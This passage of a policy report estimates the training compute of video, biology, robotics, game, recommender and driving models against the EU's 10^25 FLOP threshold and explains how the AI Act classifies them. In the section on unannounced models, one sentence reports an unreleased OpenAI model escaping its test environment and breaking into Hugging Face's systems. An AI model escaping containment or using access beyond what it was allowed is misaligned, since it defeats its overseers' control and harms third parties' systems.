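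Cosmos also shows how announced token counts can inflate compute estimates for video models. Nvidia said it trained the family on 9,000 trillion tokens. With that number, the shortcut gives 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter model, which is about 25 times what all the chips could have done in three months and would put Cosmos far above every model on Epoch AI's list. Nvidia was probably counting the raw video before compressing it.

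### Chatbots that make pictures

No image generator exceeds 10^25 FLOP if each model is put in only one category. But OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single model for text, images and audio, and it can produce all three. Its training compute is an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is an image generator above the threshold as well as a general language model.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that compute went into images. If more than about a quarter did, image training alone exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The estimate may also be too low, because Epoch AI based it on language tests, and compute that mainly improved GPT-4o's images might not have raised those scores.

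Meta's Chameleon-34B, from May 2024, better illustrates the mixture. *Compute-intensive models* estimates its training compute at 1.65 × 10^24 FLOP, coincidentally the same as its figure for Movie Gen. Judging by the table's notes on the training data, roughly 37% of Chameleon's training tokens were pieces of images. Meta then released a version that accepts images but produces only text, so a count based on released abilities would leave out an image generator that Meta had already trained.

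Database labels can mislead about what a model generates. *Compute-intensive models* lists image generation as a task for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but describes GPT-4 as producing text. A search by these labels for image generators above 10^25 FLOP would return three models, while Epoch AI counts none, and at least one of the three would be a mistake. Products can mislead in a similar way. Google offers Veo inside its Gemini chatbot, so one service can write essays and make videos even though Veo is a separate model.

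Meta used versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to caption Movie Gen's training videos. Including the compute used to train those two models would bring Movie Gen's total to about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the threshold. Few people would include it, since Meta built the Llama models for other purposes and has used them many times since. But a developer that trained a large captioning model only to make a video generator would have a weaker case for excluding that model's compute.

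## Biology, games, robotics and other fields

Outside language and video, the models closest to 10^25 FLOP are in biology and robotics. The largest ones with public compute figures used about a quarter of that amount. The largest game and image-recognition models used about 3 or 4% of it, and typical models for weather, speech and driving used less than 1%.

### The largest models by field

The last column of the table shows how many times more compute each model would have needed to reach 10^25 FLOP. The weather, speech and driving models are well-documented examples, and larger ones may exist.

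| Field | Model and developer | Date | Compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics, with base models | PaLM-SayCan (Google) | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 |
| DNA | Evo 2 (Arc Institute) | February 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.5 |
| DNA | EDEN (Basecamp Research) | Early 2026 | 1.95 × 10^24 | 5 |
| Proteins | ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 |
| Proteins | xTrimoPGLM-100B (BioMap and Tsinghua University) | 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 17 |
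| Image recognition | ViT-22B (Google) | February 2023 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 26 |
| Games | AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | October 2017 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 30 |
| Robotics, robot training only | GR00T-N1.5 (Nvidia) | June 2025 | 1 × 10^23 | 100 |
| Weather | Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 2023 | 4 × 10^22 | 250 |
| Speech | Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | November 2023 | Under 2 × 10^22 | Over 500 |
| Driving | GAIA-1 (Wayve) | September 2023 | 1.6 × 10^22 | About 600 |

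Evo 2 learns to predict DNA much as a chatbot learns to predict text, with each letter of DNA as one token. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D shortcut gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but this estimate is rough because Evo 2 replaces much of the usual attention with operations that need less compute. According to NVIDIA, training used 2,048 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about a month to train Evo 2 and less than five months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

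The figure for EDEN comes from its developers. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) used the model to design possible antibiotics and proteins that insert genes into human DNA. EDEN has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the reported total.

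ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM-100B process proteins as strings of amino acids. Newer protein models are not always larger. ESMC 6B, which Biohub (2026) released in May, took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*. That is less than a quarter of ESM3's total.

DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero play 29 million games against itself. Assuming about 210 moves per game, and the 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move that Erben and colleagues estimated:

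(2.9 × 10^7) × 210 × (5.4 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

No later game model with a public compute figure has used more. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2019. It is a third game model above 10^23 FLOP and is not in Rahman and colleagues' 2024 dataset. OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, used 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

ViT-22B was the only large image-recognition model that Rahman and colleagues found near the frontier. Google trained the 22-billion-parameter model for 177,000 steps, with about 65,000 images per step, and split each image into 256 patches that serve as tokens. Estimating six FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

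The weather and driving figures are estimates based on the chips used and the training time. Huawei trained each of Pangu-Weather's four models for 16 days on 192 Nvidia V100 chips, which is about 10^22 FLOP per model if the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. Wayve trained the two main parts of GAIA-1, which generates driving scenes, for 15 days on a total of 96 A100 chips. Companies with large fleets of cars may have trained far larger models without publishing the details.

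Whisper large-v3, which transcribes speech, was trained on five million hours of audio, all of it used twice. It divides each 30 seconds into 1,500 time steps, so it processed about 1.8 trillion steps in training. Even if every step used all 1.55 billion parameters, the total would be only 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. At least one other audio model used more compute, since Rahman and colleagues' dataset already included audio among the fields with models above 10^23 FLOP.

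### Two ways to measure a robot model

Robotics has two rows because many robot models contain a general model. Epoch AI counts all the compute used to train any parameters that affect the robot's actions. PaLM-SayCan therefore reaches 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because it uses PaLM, a Google language model, to choose the robot's next action. Google did not train PaLM further for this, and Epoch AI treats PaLM-SayCan as an outlier.

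The next largest robot model, apart from another system built on PaLM, is a video model from Nvidia's Cosmos family that researchers fine-tuned to control a robot arm. It used 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, again mostly from the original model's training. Among the ten robot models for which Epoch AI separated out the robot-specific training, GR00T-N1.5 used the most compute for that training, about 10^23 FLOP.

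These totals leave out the compute used to generate training data. Nvidia used Cosmos to generate data for GR00T-N1. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Cosmos model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the figure in *Compute-intensive models*. Adding Epoch AI's estimate to the 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for GR00T-N1 itself gives less than a third of 10^25 FLOP.

### Why these fields use less compute

Robotics is short of training data. Chatbot developers can start with text from the internet, but no comparable store of recorded robot movements exists, and collecting them takes robots, people and time. Epoch AI notes that some of the largest public robotics datasets are tiny compared with the training data of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A lack of money is less likely to explain why robot models use less compute, because many of the best ones come from companies that also train enormous chatbots.

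Weather models are also limited by the supply of real data. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on 39 years of global records, and developers cannot get a second historical record by spending more. They can add simulated weather, but the model then also learns the simulation's errors.

In biology, the evidence on data is less clear. Most gene-sequence models train on versions of public collections, and 80% of them used one with fewer than 250 million sequences, according to pharmaphorum's *Basecamp lifts veil on Trillion Gene Atlas genomics push*. But developers can find much more if they look for it. Profluent, a protein-design company, trained its largest model on about 3.4 billion protein sequences. Its chief executive, Ali Madani, told Fortune (2025) that protein developers are nowhere near running out of data.

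Developers also have enough DNA data to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. A model of Evo 2's size would reach that threshold with about 42 trillion tokens, or nearly five passes through Evo 2's dataset of 8.8 trillion letters. A model with about 180 billion parameters would reach it with the 9.3 trillion tokens that Evo 2 used. It is unclear whether either model would be much better than Evo 2.

Budgets are smaller in biology. Universities made the vast majority of the publicly documented models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey of 1,196 recent models. Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars, which is more than most academic groups can afford. About a fifth of the models are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, most often from the ESM-2 family of protein models.

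Biological AI is well funded, but much of the money goes into measurements. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced $1.8 billion in commitments from government agencies, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, including over $500 million that the US government had already invested. The money is for data, measurement technology and computation. It would pay for 36 training runs at $50 million each, so the funders evidently consider better data more urgent than one very large model.

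Developers had the data and money to train game-playing models with more compute, but little reason to do so. A program that plays against itself can produce as many games as its developer wants, and DeepMind could have afforded a larger run. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which had already defeated the world's best players, by 89 games to 11. A stronger Go program would have offered little further benefit and had few customers.

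General models now do some image recognition. Chatbots can describe photographs, so fewer developers need a separate, very large model for the task. Google used its image model ViT-22B as a component of PaLI-X, a model for images and text, and then built the robot model RT-2 on PaLI-X.

General-purpose language models may also be taking over some of the work of protein models. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested how well language models predict the next amino acid when given the beginning of a little-studied bacterial protein. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model in the comparison, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched the largest of them, which has 10 billion parameters. Both Claude models could also make these predictions for proteins first published after their training. Predicting the next amino acid is much easier than designing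 a useful protein, but a company whose chatbot can do both has less reason to train a separate protein model with 10^25 FLOP.

### What more compute buys

The measurements don't support a general rule that extra compute helps narrow models less, which could be another reason they stay small. In biology, the gains from extra compute seem to depend heavily on the data.

Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESM2, an earlier family of protein models, improved less and less as the models got larger. For its successor, ESMC, the developers expanded the training set from about 50 million sequences to 2.8 billion. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* describes how they measured how much information about a protein's structure the model had learned from sequences alone. This improved by a roughly constant amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, with no levelling off up to 6 billion parameters.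 However, the developers trained only three sizes, and 10^25 FLOP is about 42 times the compute used to train the largest.

Munsamy and colleagues tested the effect of data more directly. They trained a pair of DNA models at each of three sizes (100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters), one on public data and the other on Basecamp's own collection, with 350 billion DNA letters in both cases. Extra compute reduced prediction errors faster with Basecamp's data, which has much longer unbroken stretches of DNA. Basecamp has a commercial interest in this result, but the result fits what happened with ESMC.

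Robot models improve with scale too. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Thompson, 2024) combined results from 327 papers and found that performance follows a power law in data, model size and compute, as it does for language models. This means each tenfold increase in resources reduces the error by about the same proportion. Robotics developers therefore have good reason to scale up if they can get the data.

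Epoch AI's 2026 survey concludes that the amount and quality of data limit biological AI more than compute does. That seems right for now, so a large new dataset could suddenly make much bigger training runs worthwhile.

### When a narrow model could cross the line

If the largest model in a field has used C FLOP, and that record grows by a factor of g each year, the field reaches 10^25 FLOP after t years:

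t = ln(10^25 / C) / ln(g)

If a field's largest training run used 10^24 FLOP, its record would reach 10^25 FLOP in 1.4 years at fivefold yearly growth, 1.7 years at fourfold and 3.3 years at twofold. Such a field can therefore reach the threshold within one or two years, but only if its record keeps growing about as fast as that of chatbots.

In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that training compute for biological sequence models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over the previous six years. Using more data, Villalobos and Atanasov later found that the rapid growth had ended in 2021. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for the largest protein and DNA language models is growing 3.7-fold a year (uncertainty range 2.0 to 6.0). Specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, use about a tenth as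 much compute, and their compute is growing an estimated 2.2-fold a year (1.1 to 7.4).

Epoch AI's trend line for robotics rises from 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP in January 2018 to 2.3 × 10^24 in August 2025, or about 4.5-fold a year. Applying these rates to the largest models gives the following dates. The robotics rows exclude the two systems built on PaLM.

| Field | Starting point (FLOP) | Yearly growth | Years to 10^25 | Crossing date |
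|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and DNA language models | 2.2 × 10^24, February 2025 | 3.7 | 1.1 | Spring 2026 |
| The same, at the slow end of the range | 2.2 × 10^24, February 2025 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Spring 2027 |
| Specialised protein models | About 2 × 10^23, early 2025 | 2.2 | 5.0 | Early 2030 |
| Robotics, with base models | 1.4 × 10^24, June 2025 | 4.5 | 1.3 | Autumn 2026 |
| Robotics, robot training only | 1 × 10^23, June 2025 | 4.5 | 3.1 | Mid-2028 |

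The first date has passed, and no biology model is known to have crossed 10^25 FLOP. EDEN appeared about a year after Evo 2 and used slightly less compute, so the publicly known maximum did not grow in that time. If growth resumed from Evo 2's level at the end of 2026, a biology model would cross the threshold in early 2028 at the 3.7-fold annual rate and in early 2029 at the twofold rate. A well-funded company could do it sooner, since the run would take only a few months on a modest number of chips.

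A robot model will probably exceed 10^25 FLOP soon if the compute used to train its base model is counted, and one may already have done so. Google built Gemini Robotics on its general Gemini 2.0 models, and if the base model exceeded the threshold, so does the robot model. Epoch AI could not estimate the compute of Gemini Robotics. Robot training alone will take much longer to reach the threshold, and the 2028 date depends on compute for robot training growing as fast as the combined total has.

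Biology models can inherit compute as well. Hugging Face's *Carbon-X*, a DNA model with 15 billion parameters, is labeled Qwen3, the name of Alibaba's family of general language models. If its developers started from the Qwen3 model of about that size, which Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens, it inherited about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Evo 2's total.

Games show why such projections are unreliable. Training compute across AI has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a game model would have crossed 10^25 FLOP in early 2020, a little over two years after AlphaGo Zero. Instead, AlphaGo Zero has held the record for games for nine years. Image recognition, speech, weather and driving lack reliable growth rates of their own, so there is no sound basis for estimating when models in those fields will cross the threshold.

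### The lower line for biological sequences

US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including their security and safety test results, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower.

When that threshold was set, xTrimoPGLM-100B already exceeded it by a factor of six, and Epoch AI counted more than a dozen other models within a factor of ten of it. ESM3, ESMC 6B, Evo 2 and EDEN have since exceeded it too. All five models are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a rule based only on the EU threshold would not cover them.

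For biology, the more pressing worry is too little coverage. A model that helps design proteins or genomes might also help someone make a virus more dangerous, and few developers take precautions. In its 2026 survey, Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other models. It found documented risk assessments for 2.5% of all the models.

A lower compute threshold would not fix this on its own, because what a biology model can do depends heavily on its data. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data. When they tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were close to random. They warn that further training could undo this protection, and anyone can download the model. Still, Evo 2's training compute was 22 times the old US threshold, while a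 far smaller model trained on dangerous viruses could fall below it.

The survey lists 38 models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Many such models have good uses, like predicting which variants will spread. But a regulator worried about engineered viruses would learn more from a list of models trained on this kind of data than from a list of the largest biology models.

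## What public databases miss

Epoch AI can list only models that leave some public trace, such as a product launch, a test score or a technical paper. How much the missing models would change the mix of models on the list depends on their type. Adding 20 chatbots to the current 33 models would lower the share of video generators from 9% to 6%. Adding ten video and driving models instead would raise the share of non-language models from 9% to 30%.

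### A search that favours language models

Researchers can find a large chatbot from an obscure developer through its high score on a language test. Video generators and driving systems have no common test, so researchers have to already know which developers to check.

Rahman and colleagues' 2024 search shows how this favours language models. They checked the top model on every test with more than 100 submitted results on Papers With Code, a website that collected research papers and test results. Small fields probably have few tests with that many results. They also searched the web in 15 languages besides English, and found many unfamiliar models through the Chinese search engine Baidu. But their search terms included "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model", which are more likely to turn up a chatbot than a driving system.

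Secrecy helps explain why image, video and robotics models were more common among the models with unconfirmed compute. Rahman and colleagues cite Runway's Gen-2 video generator as an example of a commercial product with undisclosed training details. Robotics developers often have to collect their own private data, which outsiders can't measure.

Even the unconfirmed group may contain too few narrow models, because the researchers left out any model with fewer than 3 billion parameters. That rule would exclude an image generator with 2 billion parameters, even if it had trained on about 3.6 billion 768-pixel images, enough to pass 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D shortcut.

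The bias is limited, though, because Rahman and colleagues also searched the academic literature and found no large models that their other methods had missed. They would probably have found a large biology model described in a well-known paper. For the 2025 list, Epoch AI also reviewed all recent releases from seven major developers, whatever the type of model. The most likely omissions are therefore commercial models from other companies, such as a video start-up or a carmaker, and unreleased models from any company.

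### The 22 uncertain models and newer releases

Epoch AI could not rule out some of the 22 models because its estimated range for their training compute included 10^25 FLOP. It had too little information to make an estimate for the others, but their leaderboard rankings and their developers' resources made a large training run seem possible.

Epoch AI names only two of the 22 models, the video generators Kling and Seedance. If only those two exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the list would have five video generators among 35 models, or 14%. If all 22 did and the other 20 were general models, it would have five among 55, or 9%, the same share as now.

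Public databases have a larger gap for leading models released since mid-2025, with compute figures for very few of them. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in the following months. The type of these models is still clear without compute figures, since a new version of GPT or Claude, for example, is a general language model.

These releases probably haven't raised the share of narrow models much. If they had the same mix as the models from the first half of 2025, with one video generator for every 11 general models, video generators would still make up about 9% of the total.

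### Models that nobody announced

Some developers may train large models and keep them secret, and Rahman and colleagues say they don't know how many. Companies that sell cybersecurity or other business software also publish little about how their products work. The researchers mention two cybersecurity examples, Darktrace and McAfee.

Not every commercial AI product has its own large model. The chat service YouChat and the writing service rytr used OpenAI's GPT models. Microsoft and Salesforce offered chatbots that might have used the companies' own models or OpenAI's. Assuming that every product with an undisclosed model has its own would therefore overstate how many large models public databases miss.

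In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the EU's enforcement. OpenAI was still testing the model internally.

Developers of general models have good reasons to keep a large model private for a while, including safety tests and further training. The developer of a specialised model usually needs paying customers, so it has to tell them that the model exists. The main exception is a specialised model that a company uses inside its own service.

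### Recommenders and driving models

A recommender predicts which posts, videos, products or advertisements a person will respond to. Google, Meta and ByteDance all run large recommenders and have enough chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run. Epoch AI reviewed the models these companies had released, so it could have missed recommenders that they use but have not released.

A recommender's parameter count can be a misleading guide to its training compute. Many of the parameters are in large tables, with a row for each user, video or product. Each training example uses only a few rows, so most parameters take no part in the calculation. If a recommender with a trillion parameters uses only a billion per example, putting the full trillion into the 6 × N × D shortcut would make the compute estimate a thousand times too high.

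Training may also have no clear end, because a company can keep updating the model as people click. Suppose a billion people each see 500 items a day, and the recommender learns from every item as if it were one token. If it uses 1 billion parameters at a time, the daily training compute is:

6 × 10^9 × (5 × 10^11) = 3 × 10^21 FLOP

At that rate, the total would take about nine years to reach 10^25 FLOP. With 10 billion parameters in use, it would take 11 months, but a model that large would be expensive to run because the service has to choose items for all those people almost instantly. Someone would also have to decide when years of updates amounted to a new model, which would restart the count.

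Driving models could reach 10^25 FLOP sooner. Wayve's GAIA-1 used far less, but Wayve trained it on only 96 chips. A carmaker with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month if it used all of them to train one model.

A carmaker with a large fleet could also collect enough video. If it divided the footage into tokens as Meta did for Movie Gen, a model with 10 billion parameters would exceed 10^25 FLOP after training on at most 10 million hours of video. A million cars, each recording with one camera for an hour of driving a day, would collect that much in ten days.

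Much of this footage would be repetitive, and a model that runs inside a car cannot be very large. The carmaker could still train a much bigger model in a data centre and use it to train the smaller one. Large companies have enough hardware and data that one or two driving models or recommenders above 10^25 FLOP would not be surprising.

### How many hidden models would change the picture?

Suppose a list has n models, of which k are non-language models, and x more non-language models are missing. Their true share is then (k + x) / (n + x). To reach a share p, the number of missing models must be:

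x = (p × n − k) / (1 − p)

The full list has 33 models, three of which are video generators. For video generators to reach 20% of the total, there would need to be at least five hidden ones, since (0.2 × 33 − 3) / 0.8 = 4.5. Without the speculative entries, the list has 23 models and no video generators.

These calculations assume that the list includes every general model, but Grok 4 is missing. The last two rows of the table therefore use a fixed total number of models. One row counts all 22 uncertain models as above 10^25 FLOP. The other uses Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026.

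| Assumption | Known non-language models | Hidden ones needed for 20% | Hidden ones needed for one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, no general models missing | 3 of 33 | 5 | 12 |
| No speculative entries, no general models missing | 0 of 23 | 6 | 12 |
| All 22 uncertain models above the line | 3 of 55 | 8 of the 22 | 16 of the 22 |
| 77 models in total | 3 of 77 | 13 of the 44 missing | 23 of the 44 missing |

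Counting Aramco Metabrain as a narrow model would lower each of these numbers by one or two.

Five non-language models could plausibly have exceeded 10^25 FLOP without being listed, such as Kling, Seedance, Sora 2, a newer version of Veo and one driving model. But if there are 77 models in total, 13 of the missing models, or about 30%, would have to be non-language for such models to make up 20% of the total. That is more than three times the video share on the known list. It could happen if most of the leading video generators since mid-2025 exceeded the threshold, along with several recommenders and driving models.

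It is much less plausible that one third of the models are non-language models. In the 77-model case, that would require more than half of the missing models to be of this kind, even though the companies best able to train at this scale keep releasing new chatbots.

### The EU's missing list

An official list could replace some of this guesswork. Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article doesn't set a deadline for publication.

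The Commission does not appear to have published the list yet. In late October 2026, the *Article 52* page on its AI Act website had the text of this requirement but no link to a list. Its July press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions a "first list", but this is a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content.

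The European Commission should already have much of the information it needs. Developers have had to notify it of their most advanced models since August 2025, and it confirms that its AI Office has received information from them. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, so the AI Office must have had at least a working idea of which providers those were.

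The Commission sent requests to more than 30 providers but did not name them all, Huxiu reports. That number can't be compared directly with the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, because some recipients may have no model above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article that cites the news site heise.

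Even a published official list could omit many models above 10^25 FLOP. It would cover only general-purpose models, so it would probably exclude recommender and driving models. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. Epoch AI's 33 models all date from before August 2025, so if few of them appeared on the list, that would not prove Epoch AI's estimates wrong.

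The number of entries would also differ because one entry could cover several versions from the same pretraining run. The European Commission notes that, for the same reason, a new release may still have until 2027 to comply if its developer built it on a model already on the market before August 2025.

Public databases could also miss secret models. Huxiu points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that only experiments with a model may therefore never have to report it. But internal use can count as putting a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service for customers in the EU.

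### Training-data summaries

The public can already read summaries of some models' training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish one, even if the model is open-source. This includes providers of video generators that count as general-purpose models.

Many of these summaries are missing or hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab searched for them in early August and found 39, as it reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It judged that another 20 models should have had one, not counting models that have until 2027 to comply. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, though the lab notes that Sol might not need a separate one if OpenAI built it on Luna.

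The number of summaries also does not reliably indicate the number of models. Google used one document for a family of Gemma and Gemini Pro models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family.

The lab gives no breakdown by modality. It found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, so it had none from Kuaishou or ByteDance that could help settle the uncertainty about Kling and Seedance.

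A count by modality would show which kinds of general-purpose models were on the EU market, but not which were above 10^25 FLOP. Providers of much smaller models must also publish summaries, since the Commission's rough guide for a general-purpose model starts at 10^23 FLOP. The summaries are rarely detailed enough to support a compute estimate. The lab mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness.

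## How existing rules sort these models

In the EU, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic-risk duties only if the model is also general-purpose. That condition normally excludes protein models, game-playing programs and recommendation systems, however much training compute they used, but it probably doesn't exclude video generators. California and New York have a similar condition, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

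### The Commission's test for generality

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on whether the model can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which is hard for a developer to measure. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission therefore added a simpler test. A model should count as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP.
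- It can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is roughly the compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Such a model reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, if training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Any model above 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold by a factor of at least 100, so its status depends on what it can produce.

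The Commission put language first because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but says they can still be general-purpose because a model that turns text into pictures can produce a great variety of them for many uses.

The test is only indicative. A model that passes it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, and a model that fails it can still be general-purpose if it turns out to be unusually versatile. The guidelines include these examples, all trained with 10^24 FLOP:

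| What the model does | Passes the two-part test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of it | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Generates music from text prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Generates sound effects and some poor-quality speech | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | No |
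| Fills in missing parts of images | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |

Each "No" in the last column assumes that the model can do only the narrow task well.

Some of the Commission's examples fit poorly with its test or with each other. It treats the two image-repair models as passing because they generate images, although the test refers to generating images from text. It also considers a music generator narrow and a video generator potentially general, even though both turn a written request into a huge variety of content.

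These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer can conclude without permission that its model is narrow, but it takes the risk of being wrong. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

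### Contesting the presumption

A provider that accepts that its model is general-purpose can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission decides whether to accept that argument. Under Article 52, the provider must send its arguments with the notification that the model has crossed, or will cross, the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts, so a provider may present its arguments before it has trained the model.

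The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. A provider contesting the presumption should add test results, or forecast results if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size, training data, inputs and outputs.

A provider's most direct argument against the presumption is that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider must prove this with evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, its test scores, and anything else that affects its abilities. The standard changes over time because the Commission does not think "most advanced" refers to a fixed level of capability.

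A provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it is among the most advanced, but it can't cite safeguards as a reason. For example, the developer of a video generator could not escape classification by promising to watermark every clip and block requests for fake news footage. The Commission would treat these measures as risk management, which the provider has to do anyway.

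The provider's duties continue while it contests the presumption, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission plans to reject the provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

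This procedure does little to help models that fall behind after release, because a provider presents its arguments when it notifies the Commission, and the model may well be near the frontier then. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52 lets providers request a reassessment after six months if the Commission designated their model on its own initiative, but it has no matching procedure for models classified because of their compute. Most of the general models on Epoch AI's list were at or near the frontier when they were released, so their providers would have had a weak case at notification, the only time the article clearly allows them to make one.

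### Five cases under the EU rules

The table shows how the EU rules apply to three real models and two hypothetical ones, assuming that each provider offers its model in the EU and, if it has to notify the Commission, does so in late 2026.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | General-purpose? | Presumed to have systemic risk? | Contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on capability |
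| Aramco Metabrain | 1.05 × 10^25 | Probably | Yes, if the announced figures are right | Yes, on compute, generality and capability |
| Veo 3 | Unknown, possibly above 10^25 | Probably | Yes, if above 10^25 | Yes, on generality and capability |
| Imaginary protein model | 2 × 10^25 | No | No | Only if it can also write text or is unusually versatile |
| Imaginary recommender | 2 × 10^25 | No | No | Only if it can also write text or is unusually versatile |

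Huawei would have a good case for Pangu Ultra. The model is only about 10% above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 45 times as much compute. Pangu Ultra is also far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The case would have been harder to make in 2025, when Huawei was presenting the model as competitive with DeepSeek-R1.

Aramco could first challenge the compute estimate, whose 5% margin over the threshold is barely large enough to express in two significant figures. If Aramco's own records put Metabrain below 10^25 FLOP, the presumption would not apply. Its argument that the model is narrow would be weaker, because Metabrain writes text and Aramco planned to use it for very different kinds of work. Aramco could make much the same argument about capability as Huawei.

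Veo 3 is the hardest case. It generates video from text, a capability the Commission names in its test, and can also generate speech. Google could compare it with a leading chatbot and point out that Veo can't write software or explain chemistry. The Commission could instead compare it with other video generators, and Veo 3 was one of the best of those when it came out. The guidelines don't settle which comparison applies. The first seems closer to the Act's purpose, since a model that excels at one thing lacks the range of abilities that made lawmakers worry about the most advanced general-purpose models. But Google would bear the burden of proof, and even if it won, the Commission could still designate Veo for other reasons, such as its number of users.

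The protein model would be outside the rules even if it were trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because a string of amino acids is not language in the Commission's sense. The Commission could not designate it either, however dangerous it was, because it can designate only general-purpose models. A protein model built on a chatbot might be treated differently if it could still hold a conversation.

A recommender that only ranks posts is outside the rules for the same reason a weather model is. It might affect society far more than Pangu Ultra does, but the EU addresses those effects in a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their recommenders. A recommender that also wrote posts or answered questions would be closer to a general-purpose model.

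The EU rules therefore exclude the two models with the most compute in the table and presume that two models barely above the 10^25 FLOP threshold have systemic risk. Among the narrow models that might soon exceed that threshold, video generators are the main kind the presumption is likely to cover.

### US rules at 10^26

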